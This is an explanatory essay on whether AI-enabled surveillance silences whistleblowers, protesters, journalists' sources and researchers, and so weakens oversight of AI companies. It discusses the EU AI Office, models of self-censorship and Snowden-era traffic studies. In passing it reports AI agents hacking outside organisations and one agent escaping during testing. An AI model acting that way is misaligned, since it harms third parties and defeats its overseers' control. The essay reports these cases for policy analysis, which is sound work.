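# AI surveillance and the public's capacity to oversee AI

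## What the claim says and how the public oversees AI

Surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about people by a state, an employer or a company. For most of its history it took a lot of labour, because somebody had to follow the suspect, open the letters or listen to the tape. Artificial intelligence (AI) removes much of that labour. In AI-enabled surveillance, software identifies people, reads what they write or draws inferences about them that once needed human analysts.

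Critics of the practice usually write about privacy, error and discrimination. A further worry concerns AI itself. The public learns part of what it knows about powerful AI companies from people who run some risk by speaking, such as protesters, employees who report wrongdoing, journalists' sources and independent researchers. If surveillance frightens or exposes these people, the public may become less able to find out what the companies are doing and to press them to change. Spelled out, the claim is a chain of four links:

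1. AI makes monitoring cheaper and more revealing.
2. People come to expect that someone will identify them, or someone does in fact identify them.
3. Fewer of them protest, report wrongdoing, talk to reporters or publish research.
4. Formal oversight of AI then receives less information and less pressure.

All four have to hold for the conclusion to follow, and each needs its own evidence. The fall in cost is probably the least disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, holds that AI greatly reduces the time and labour that corporations and governments need to process personal data. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), who reported on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013, recalls that the agency collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked for results, the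 agency could point to one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball says language models now remove that limit on analysis.

The claim that cheap monitoring leads to silence also has advocates. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, argue that people under automated surveillance will censor themselves and conform, and that dissent will become rarer. They write about democracy and social change in general, so extending their claim to the oversight of AI requires a separate argument about how regulators and legislatures get information.

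Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse. A chilling effect is a reduction in lawful speech, association or inquiry caused by fear of surveillance or punishment. Self-censorship is narrower and means saying less than one wants to in order to avoid a penalty or disapproval. Deterrence stops an act by making people expect bad consequences, so it works only on those who know or suspect that someone is watching. Pre-emption stops an act by finding the people behind it and intervening against them, which works even if they suspect nothing.

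*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a case of pre-emption in Moscow, where the metro has a face-recognition payment system called Sfera. Residents who had joined earlier anti-government protests reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any planned protest. Such arrests can stop people from protesting even if they are not afraid, though news of the arrests may well frighten others. A survey asking people whether they feel watched would therefore miss part of what surveillance does.

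### Who oversees AI, and with what

A developer is an organisation that builds AI models. A deployer, which may be a firm or a government agency, puts AI systems to use. Formal oversight is scrutiny of developers or deployers by bodies with legal powers, such as regulators, courts, legislatures and mandated auditors. In the United States, for example, congressional committees oversee federal agencies, including their use of AI, through hearings, investigations and control of budgets.

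The European Union has given a regulator some of the most far-reaching powers over developers. Its AI Act divides enforcement between EU bodies and national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the systems that a provider builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities.

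*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the office's powers over AI developers in rising order of severity. The office can demand technical documents. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that extends to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In practice the office starts more gently, and the European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as its first tool of choice.

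These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from the two companies hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and turned to formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report.

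Christoph calls the power to demand documents the foundation of the whole arrangement, because the office cannot tell whether a developer is complying without reliable facts about its model. Developers hold most of those facts. This was the central complaint of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former staff of AI companies published in June 2024. The signatories wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems, had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and had only weak duties to share information with governments. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

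The letter predates the AI Office's enforcement powers, so the duty to disclose is now stronger in Europe than when the signatories wrote. But a power to demand documents yields only what somebody thought to ask for, in the form the organisation recorded it. Sania and colleagues report that American police officers who search the licence-plate database of Flock Safety, a private camera company, must log the purpose of each search, and many enter purposes too vague for an auditor to use. The European Commission recognises that some violations might go undetected without whistleblowers, and its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites people who work with AI providers to report in confidence.

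A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public. Whistleblowing, protest and public criticism, journalism, and independent research are the informal channels that supply formal oversight with facts and pressure. Pressure matters as well as facts because a regulator may know of a problem for a long time before anyone pressures it to act.

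Political scientists describe this division of labour with two metaphors from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer carries out inspections itself, while in "fire alarm" oversight it waits for someone else to report a problem. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains that fire alarms are attractive because a third party, or "sentinel", does the monitoring and the overseer gets the warning with little or no effort. The prospect of an alarm may also deter the overseen organisation from misbehaving. Patrols require staff. Christoph describes the AI Office unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that supervision of general-purpose models should have at least 160 staff by 2030. An office with fewer staff than that will presumably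 rely on alarms.

Cameron and Gordon also explain why more alarms do not always mean better oversight. Sentinels have their own interests. A government office's client complains about a benefit wrongly refused but not about one wrongly granted, and an overseer stops listening to a sentinel who raises too many false alarms. In their own analysis of elections, a warning from a politician's challenger helps voters only if they can verify it with almost no effort, so trusted media and investigative reporting matter. Something similar probably holds for AI. An engineer's allegation about a model carries more weight once a reporter has seen the documents or a researcher has reproduced the behaviour. If so, surveillance that silenced only researchers would also make whistleblowers less effective.

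### Three kinds of watcher

A person thinking of speaking up about an AI company may have to consider the state, an employer and a commercial platform, each of which sees different things and can respond in different ways.

The state has the heaviest penalties because it can search, arrest, prosecute and deport people. In March 2025 the US State Department was reported to be starting a "Catch and Revoke" programme, in which AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism. Suresh Venkatasubramanian discusses the programme in *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

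Police have monitored some critics of AI. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a bulletin from the Philadelphia Police Department's fusion centre, an office that pools intelligence among police agencies. The centre had combed through social media posts against AI data centres. It warned that extremists were probably interested in attacking the buildings and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about any plan in the area. One of the posts spoke of burning data centres down, so the police had some reason to look. Police can read such posts without AI, but with AI a small office could read many more.

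An employer cannot arrest workers, but it can dismiss them, sue them and withhold their pay, and it can observe what they do during the working day. The signatures on *A Right to Warn* suggest that these powers matter to employees. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at an AI company, and four of those five withheld their names. An employer looking for a source also starts with few suspects, because few people will have known any given secret. These suspects form the anonymity set, the group of people who could plausibly have sent a message or done an act. The smaller the set, the greater the risk to each member.

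*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) gives an example of a system an employer could assemble to monitor staff, which ChatGPT designed on request. The system would take in email, workplace messages on Slack and the revision history of documents. It would look for lasting negative sentiment, talk of resigning or a sudden drop in contact with colleagues, and report weekly to the personnel department. Nobody had put the design to use. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that overseeing AI can also add to surveillance, because the records an organisation keeps to make its AI systems accountable may let it watch its employees more closely.

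A commercial platform, such as a social network, a phone service or a maker of home devices, has weaker penalties. It can suspend an account or make a post harder to find. It matters mostly because of the data it holds and who receives that data. Venkatasubramanian notes that courts have issued warrants for recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers. Ball notes that federal agencies legally buy bulk data that they can use to link an anonymous account to a name. The three watchers are therefore less separate than their powers suggest, since a state may punish a user with evidence from a platform that would never do so itself.

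### Why AI is an unusual case

An AI company under public scrutiny can also watch its critics and supply others with the tools to do so, whereas a pipeline company does not usually make the tools for watching the people who protest against it. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Flock among the private contractors' products used for surveillance at home and abroad. A large AI developer may also employ potential whistleblowers and run the platform where critics post. Independent researchers often study a model through an account that its developer can inspect and close.

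A company that has the tools may not want them used against its critics or the public. Early in 2026 the US Department of War ended a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Until then, Claude had been the only AI system inside certain classified military environments, according to The Washington Times (2026). The episode can support either side. Anthropic refused a powerful customer and lost the contract, but whether the state could use Claude for domestic surveillance had come to depend on a private company's decision.

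A dispute from November 2026 is harder to interpret. AI industry groups have been lobbying the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams and nuclear plants already have. Boguslaw's *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026) reports that the designation would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens, and that unnamed sources expect it to be used largely to surveil AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group whose report Boguslaw cites, publicly argues for the designation on the grounds that AI has spread into nearly every other critical sector instead. In October, the same group published *Stop the Chill* (2026), which objects to government agencies using AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. Wider information exchange could still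 have the effect the sources fear, whatever its supporters intend.

### What would count against the claim

The claim could fail because people might not change their behaviour under surveillance. Ball observes that most people were indifferent to Snowden's revelations and that life in London goes on under its cameras, but also that hardly anyone watches the footage. Past indifference may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave when software watches it. It is also hard to attribute silence to surveillance, because people stay silent for many other reasons. *A Right to Warn* criticises confidentiality agreements and retaliation but does not mention surveillance. To support the claim, a study has to show that surveillance makes people do less than they already would under contracts and ordinary caution.

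Surveillance might also change behaviour too little to matter, though the size of change that matters depends on the channel. Suppose that five employees know of a danger and each has an independent 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If surveillance halves each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If fifty employees know, the same halving lowers it only from near certainty to 99.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but the arithmetic suggests that the same drop in willingness to report does the most harm where few people know the facts. The harm also depends on which reports are lost, since losing mostly false alarms would do little damage to oversight.

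Finally, formal oversight might not need these channels. Independent experts with access to a model could find a danger that no employee ever reported. Amsterdam's welfare department developed a fraud-detection system, SlimmeCheck, and its developers found in testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from non-Dutch citizens. Sania and colleagues recount that city officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. The city had built the system itself and worked with outside evaluators, whereas the AI Office has to deal with private companies, and its authority over them is disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers read the AI Act's research exemption as covering the testing of models, which is when one of the agents under investigation escaped. If they are right, the office could not use the Act to make companies account for such tests, and it would have to rely on what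 companies volunteer and what insiders and outside researchers report.

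## Why people speak less when they expect to be watched

Whether insiders and outside researchers report what they know depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. According to deterrence theory, people compare the expected penalty with how much they want to speak. An engineer who expects the company to trace a leak may decide that the penalty outweighs the good of speaking. According to conformity theory, people who feel watched or unsure of the rules do what they think others would do. An engineer may stay silent without weighing the consequences, because nobody else in the office talks about such things and it feels unwise to be the first. Both theories predict silence, but they differ on who falls silent and whether being watched can cause silence without any punishment.

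### Speech as a calculated risk

The conventional explanation among lawyers is deterrence. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, credits its leading version to a 1978 article by the free speech scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer argued that courts make mistakes and defending a case is expensive, so even people who are sure their speech is lawful have a reason to keep quiet.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, put similar reasoning into a mathematical model. An authority (a government, corporation or social media platform) governs a population of citizens, employees or users. Each person has a desired level of dissent δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and chooses to express an amount a between 0 and δ. Each person also has a boldness β, which measures how much they value speaking their mind relative to avoiding punishment.

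The authority has three settings. Its tolerance τ is the level of dissent up to which it punishes nobody. Its severity ψ is the size of the penalty, and its surveillance ν runs from 0 to 1. It notices an act of dissent with probability

ν + (1 − ν)a

so stronger dissent is easier to notice. With no surveillance at all, the authority notices dissent of strength 0.3 in 30 percent of cases. With ν at 0.5 it notices 65 percent, and with ν at 1 it notices everything. A person's utility, or overall satisfaction, is

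β(1 − δ + a) − punishment

The first part is largest when a equals δ, which means that the person has said everything they wanted to say.

Suppose the punishment is uniform, so that everyone whom the authority catches above its tolerance suffers the same penalty ψ. A government that bars any reporter it considers hostile works like this. A person who wants to say more than τ then has two sensible choices, which are to stop exactly at τ and be safe, or to say everything and accept the risk. Saying everything brings an extra satisfaction of β(δ − τ) and an average penalty of ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ). The satisfaction is greater than the penalty when desired dissent exceeds a threshold:

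d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

This holds if β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ. Otherwise, the risk always outweighs the satisfaction. People who want to say no more than τ comply without giving anything up. Those who want to say an amount between τ and d censor themselves, and those who want to say more than d defy the authority.

In one example, everyone has a boldness of 2, desired dissent is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, tolerance is 0.2, and severity is 1.

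| Surveillance ν | Threshold d | Comply | Self-censor | Defy | Dissent expressed, as a share of dissent desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 20% | 25% | 55% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 75% |

In a calculation with invented inputs, going from light to total surveillance doubles the share of people who censor themselves, from about 25 to 50 percent. Total dissent falls by only about a fifth, because the people with the most to say keep saying it. Nobody has measured how bold the staff of an AI company are, for example.

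Surveillance has no effect in this model unless punishment follows. If severity is zero, the formula gives d = τ, and no one self-censors, however closely the authority watches.

Surveillance also doesn't affect whether anyone defies the authority. A person defies it only if their boldness exceeds ψ/(1 − τ), which does not depend on ν because the authority always notices someone who expresses the maximum dissent of 1, with or without surveillance. In the example, this boundary is 1.25. If everyone's boldness were 1.2, the 80 percent of people who wanted to say more than τ would all hold back even without surveillance, so adding it would change nothing. Confidentiality agreements with heavy penalties might already put employees of AI companies in that position, in which case monitoring them would silence few more.

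These calculations depend on what people believe. Daymude and colleagues show that their results still hold if people act on mistaken estimates of the authority's settings, so a bluff can work as well as a real system. Penney gives a possible example in an interview published as *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026). He says US immigration agents have told people that they are in a database of protesters, although no mass database may exist.

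### When the penalty grows with the offence

Uniform punishment leaves the strongest dissenters speaking. Proportional punishment, in which the penalty is ψ(a − τ), restrains them most. A speeding fine that rises with the driver's speed is proportional, and so are the rules of many social media platforms, which may remove a post for a small violation and ban the user for a serious one. As a person says more, both the chance that the authority notices and the size of the penalty go up, so the expected penalty climbs faster and faster while the satisfaction of speaking climbs at a steady rate. Unless surveillance is total, there is a level beyond which saying more is not worth it:

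d = ½ (τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ))

People whose desired dissent lies between τ and d say all they want to and risk a small penalty. People who want to say more cut back to d. If d is below τ, no one goes beyond τ.

If boldness stays at 2 and tolerance at 0.2 but severity rises to 3, the ceiling on dissent is about 0.41 with surveillance (ν) at 0.1. Someone whose desired dissent is 0.3 still expresses all of it, defying the authority, while someone at 0.9 says less than half of what they would like to. The ceiling drops to 0.27 when ν is 0.5, and once ν passes about 0.58, nobody goes beyond what the authority tolerates. If surveillance is total, people whose boldness at least equals the severity say everything they want to, and the rest say no more than the authority allows.

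Daymude and colleagues assume that China and Russia punish dissent proportionally and severely, and they expect mostly mild dissent there. Their example is "Lying Flat", a 2021 Chinese meme that expressed weariness with overwork and stayed largely online, where the stakes were low.

The form of the penalty could affect what the public hears about AI. A company that fires anyone who speaks to a reporter comes close to uniform punishment, which would mainly deter mild complaints. A company that sues for damages based on the seriousness of the leak comes closer to proportional punishment. Its staff might keep complaining publicly but withhold the most serious things they know. The comparison is loose, because how strongly people dissent is different from how important their information is.

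### An authority that tightens step by step

An authority that knew everyone's boldness and desired dissent could silence the whole population by tolerating no dissent, watching everything and threatening a penalty that even the boldest person would not risk. As long as people believed the threat, the authority would never have to carry it out. Real authorities know less and usually cannot introduce such a policy overnight, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that adjusts its policy gradually by trial and error.

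The simulated authority tries to reduce the total of the dissent that people express and the punishments that it imposes. It starts with moderate settings chosen at random. In each round it slightly changes one setting (tolerance, severity or surveillance) and keeps the change unless the total rises.

In one simulation run with 100,000 people, uniform punishment and an average boldness of 2, the authority began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it. Punishing most of the population would have taken a lot of resources, so it loosened its rules until it allowed all dissent near round 250. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity, and the strongest dissenters toned down their dissent to stay within the limit. Punishments rose sharply near round 750, when only the bold still defied the authority, and declined as they too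 gave in. By round 5,000 the authority had suppressed nearly all dissent. The sequence resembles Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese government invited criticism and later sent thousands of critics to penal camps and labour exile.

The outcome depends heavily on boldness. When average boldness was 8 instead of 2, the authority did not find a way to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds and kept tolerating it. Under proportional punishment, an average boldness of about 1.2 separated suppression from tolerance. Punishment is rare in both outcomes, because a tolerant authority does not want to punish and a suppressive one has hardly anyone left to punish. A low number of arrests or dismissals is therefore poor evidence that people feel free to speak.

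Daymude and colleagues conclude that early defiance may keep an authority from adopting harsher policies. They point to Green Dam, Chinese filtering software from 2009, and to Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows 11. Public backlash delayed both products, which later returned in modified form.

The simulation is a weak basis for forecasts. Each round represents days to weeks, so 5,000 rounds would last about 14 years at one a day and nearly a century at one a week. Surveillance is also free for the simulated authority, so the model cannot show how cheaper monitoring, the main thing AI offers a real authority, would change its choices. Finally, nobody can observe what people would have said without the authority, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* acknowledges that the researchers have no data to test the model. They instead offer examples,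 such as Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after a new national security law. This fits the model, but the law lowered tolerance and raised severity at the same time, and people might have done the same if they were only following one another.

### Silence without calculation

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, thinks calculation explains too little. He cites experiments in which people do not weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and research showing they seldom know what the law says. One review of crime studies found that deterrence had "modest to negligible" effects. Much of this evidence concerns offenders, though. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement and knows that the company logs every file is much better informed about the rules and the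 risk than a typical burglar. In the interview with Hendrix, Penney calls deterrence theory weakened but not fully discredited, because it needs specific conditions that are often missing.

In Penney's alternative account, people who are unsure whether an act is legal or will attract attention look to social norms, their sense of what others do or approve of. Following a norm saves effort, is often right and avoids disapproval. Penney therefore sees a chilling effect as an act of conformity, with the legal penalty secondary.

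The classic evidence comes from the 1930s, when the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move in the dark, and people who were alone gave widely different answers. People who answered aloud in groups of three settled on similar distances, and they kept to the group's answer when they were later tested alone. In more recent experiments that Penney cites, Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel found that people relied more on social norms when the law was more ambiguous. However, Sherif's participants had nothing to lose, and judging a light is very different from reporting an employer.

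Conformity can also reinforce itself, even when no state or employer is watching. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a "spiral of silence". People who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view seem rarer than it is, so still more people who hold it keep quiet. Gibson (2025), in *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'*, discusses why Americans have become less likely to voice political opinions, and links their declining trust in one another to polarisation between the parties.

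The most direct test of whether being watched matters by itself is the "watching eyes" experiment. In these experiments, people near a picture of a pair of eyes have behaved more honestly or generously, although they knew nobody was there. Deterrence theory has trouble explaining this result, because no one could punish them. But the result is disputed. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that such images do not make people more generous, while another found that they reduce antisocial behaviour. Penney acknowledges the failed replications but still draws on the effect. Even if the effect is real, pictures that discourage cheating might not make people less willing to voice criticism.

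Penney also argues that fear of the law cannot explain why people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects after the Snowden revelations, because reading them carried no apparent legal risk. Daymude and colleagues cite his study of this drop in support of their own model. Both interpretations are possible. Some readers may have feared ending up on a watchlist, which is a kind of penalty, while others may have been conforming to a sense that respectable people would not look up such things.

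### What makes the pressure stronger

Penney's book *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age* (2025) develops the theory into four factors: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and power and authority. He argues in the introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, that these factors compound, so a person who faces surveillance, unclear rules and a personal threat will hold back more than someone who faces only one. Power and authority set a chilling effect apart from ordinary peer pressure, because the watcher is a government, a police force or a wealthy company.

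Penney argues that surveillance affects people most when it is personal. Knowing that the government watches everyone has some effect, but having good reason to think that it has singled out you or your group has a much larger one. The introduction describes Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020, dozens of police officers surrounded his apartment over his use of a megaphone at a protest. They carried a facial identification report with a photo from his Instagram account, and the police later confirmed that they had used face recognition. The charges came to nothing, but Ingram has since moderated his campaigning, withdrawn from social events and turned down what he called a dream job. Deterrence theory explains at least the change in his campaigning equally well, because he had learned that the police could find him and would come.

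Penney holds that humans evolved to seek safety in the group when threatened, so people may censor themselves without being aware of it, and surveys would not detect this. The theory also implies that people may conform by repeating the approved opinion as well as by staying silent, and that they follow the norms of the group they identify with. Someone who feels threatened and belongs to an extreme or abusive group may therefore become more extreme.

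Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates the theory with passengers who line up at a crowded bus stop although no rule requires it. If a bus queue is a chilling effect, the term covers much of ordinary manners as well as lawful speech or action that people give up out of fear. A theory broad enough to explain politeness, silence and extremism is also hard to disprove, unless it specifies in advance which norm people will follow.

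### What AI might add

Schneier and Penney apply the four factors to AI in their 2026 essay. Computers have long recorded where people go, whom they contact and what they buy. Schneier and Penney expect that systems using AI to interpret such data will detect even minor offences such as littering or jaywalking, link them to a person's official record, and notify the person and the authorities at once. They compare these systems to speed cameras that can enforce any rule.

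Schneier and Penney's example from China combines several factors. Lao Duan lost his job, could not repay his loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, a camera system recognised him at a major intersection and showed his face, name and identity number on a large billboard, with a message that he was untrustworthy. The system observed him, singled him out and acted with the authority of the state. Schneier and Penney argue that the effects of these factors add up, and that AI combines them more completely and persistently than the FBI's index cards or East Germany's informers could.

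They offer no measurements for this, and most of what they describe lies in the future. One of the four factors may even move in the opposite direction. A system that immediately reports each violation to the offender leaves less doubt about what the rules are and who is watching, and by Penney's theory, less uncertainty should mean less conformity. The result would probably depend on the kind of rule. People can learn exactly how fast they may drive, but they can't know exactly which posts will be flagged by software that searches for signs of extremism.

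### Where the accounts disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether people speak less when they are watched but not punished. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, surveillance affects speech only through the severity of punishment, so it has no effect without a penalty, whereas in Penney's theory observation can itself make people speak less. A supporter of deterrence could reply that disapproval is also a penalty, so severity is never quite zero. That would bring the two accounts closer, but it leaves open whether people weigh the disapproval or avoid it by habit.

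The accounts differ more clearly on uncertainty. In the model, only the average expected penalty matters, so a person who thinks the level of surveillance is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 acts exactly like a person who knows it is 0.5. Penney would expect the uncertain person to say less. If Penney is right, an employer could silence more of its staff with a vague warning that the company "may review communications" than with a precise description of the same monitoring.

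The accounts also differ on how long silence lasts. In the model, people decide again in every round whether to speak, so they speak up as soon as the threat recedes. Sherif's participants kept to the group's answer after the group had gone. If silence persists in the same way, a company or a government could end its surveillance and still not hear from its critics for some time.

Each account leaves out things that matter for a real population. In the model, the authority never punishes anyone for dissent it tolerates, but real AI systems flag some people by mistake. People in the model speak because they like to speak their mind, not because they hope to change anything, so their beliefs about whether others will join them have no effect. They also have no friends or colleagues. In an appendix, Daymude and colleagues explore the effect of people shifting their boldness or desired dissent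 towards the average of those around them. Because very few people start out both bold and strongly opposed, this almost always moves the dissidents towards the cautious majority. A bold minority could shift the majority only if its members were far better connected than everyone else. Real protest movements sometimes grow from a small minority, so influence cannot work through averaging alone.

Penney's theory centres on social influence but has no equation for how much silence a given amount of surveillance will cause. It also has more difficulty explaining people who speak up against the norms of everyone around them, as some whistleblowers do. Daymude and colleagues can attribute such cases to high boldness, although they do not explain where boldness comes from.

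Both theories have trouble explaining backlash. In the model, boldness and desired dissent stay fixed, so punishment never makes anyone angrier or bolder. Yet public anger, which the equations leave out, delayed Green Dam and Recall. Penney could say that angry people are conforming to the norms of an angry group, but the theory does not predict when such a group will form. When the police use face recognition to find one protester, some people who hear of it will stay at home and others will join the next march. Neither theory predicts which group will be larger, and it may well differ from case to case.

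## What studies of chilling effects have measured

Researchers studying chilling effects can count the articles people read or the questions people answer, but they have to infer what the same people would have done if they had not felt watched. This difficulty also matters in court, where US judges have dismissed claims about surveillance because the alleged chill was "subjective" or "too speculative", as Stevens, Fussey and colleagues recount in *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (2023).

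Researchers have compared web traffic before and after a disclosure of surveillance, reminded randomly chosen people of surveillance, asked people how they would react to it, and interviewed targets of state surveillance. This evidence concerns the third link in the chain, whether people stay silent because they expect to be identified. None of it isolates the effect of AI, and most of it concerns reading, searching or answering questions, which take less courage than reporting an employer.

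### Web traffic after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013, the journalist Glenn Greenwald began publishing the documents that Snowden had leaked. They described PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency had obtained data from Microsoft, Google and other companies since 2007. Their publication gave researchers a natural experiment because the public learned about the surveillance without the surveillance changing that day.

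*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Some terms came from a list that US Department of Homeland Security analysts use to monitor social media. Others were embarrassing but harmless to national security, and Google's 50 most popular searches of the year served as a rough control. Because the government list includes innocent words such as "agriculture", almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get a person into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

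The revised version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) reports that searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 10 percent after the disclosures. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and that decline came from countries other than the United States.

The result changed between versions of the study. The 2014 version put the fall at about 4 percent. The New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), described this early finding as a small but definite change that appeared in the United States and not elsewhere, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. In the version a year later, the decline was larger and international. Both versions show a decline, but its size seems to depend on how the data are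 analysed.

Google Trends is also a limited source because it reports an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches. The index measures each term relative to all searches, so it can fall while the number of people searching for the term stays the same. IZA World of Labor adds that Google describes its method poorly and cannot always tell where a search came from.

Penney's study, published as an article in 2016, used Wikipedia's published counts of actual page views. An earlier version is in Penney's doctoral thesis, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, which matched every term in the "terrorism" category of the same government list to English Wikipedia articles. The 48 articles had about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 percent.

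A simple comparison of averages can mislead, because readership might have been falling anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the event, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the event) + error

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the growth per month before the event. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop when the event happens, and β₃ measures how much the monthly growth changes afterwards. A brief scare would produce a negative β₂ and then a recovery. A chill that deepened over time would make β₃ negative too.

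With all 48 articles included, Penney found a sudden drop of about 854,000 views a month, just under 30 percent of the total for May 2013. The change in the trend was not statistically significant. The Hamas article, which normally had about 72,000 views a month, had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. When Penney removed that article, the sudden drop shrank to about 540,000 views, just under 20 percent, and the trend changed from growth of about 30,000 views a month to a decline of about 33,000.

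The evidence for a lasting chill on Wikipedia therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney had a good reason to exclude it and reported the results both with and without it. In the second analysis, monthly views by August 2014 would have been about 1.4 million below the earlier trend, more than double the initial drop. That is a large effect to attribute to one set of disclosures, and the estimate assumes that interest in terrorism would otherwise have kept growing.

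An interrupted time series cannot separate the event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened around the same time. For example, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. If people read more about terrorism that spring and lost interest over the summer, the drop in reading would look like a chilling effect. Penney adjusted for total traffic on English Wikipedia, but that would not show whether interest in terrorism was fading, and the thesis version has no true control group.

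The Wikipedia study supports the Google study, but both rely on the same word list and the same month, so another cause of falling interest in terrorism could have affected both. A replication using a different disclosure from a different year would be more convincing.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* examines whether Americans acted to protect their privacy, using data on Bing searches, visits to web pages about privacy, and use of privacy tools over the 30 weeks after the disclosures. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 percent at first but returned to their earlier level or below by the second week. Use of Tor, a system that hides who is visiting which website, rose by at most 10 percent, and only from the third to the fifth week. The birth of Prince George in July led to far more searches than PRISM did, although the media continued to cover surveillance throughout.

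These results make it less likely that millions of people stayed anxious enough to keep changing what they read. They do not directly contradict the traffic studies, because someone can avoid looking up bombs without reading about privacy or installing Tor.

Tor traffic is also easy to misread. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* mentions a fivefold rise in Tor users in the summer and autumn of 2013 as a possible reaction to the disclosures, but *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* attributes the September surge to cybercriminals misusing the network.

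### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

Researchers can avoid mistaking the effect of a coincidental news event for a chilling effect by running an experiment. If they remind a random half of a group that the government may be watching, news events affect both halves equally, so any difference between the halves comes from the reminder.

*Under Surveillance* (2016), by Elizabeth Stoycheff, who teaches journalism at Wayne State University, reports an experiment on the spiral of silence. According to Motherboard, some of the 255 American participants read messages about government surveillance before they all saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. Stoycheff then compared how willing participants were to give their opinion, depending on whether they thought most others agreed with them.

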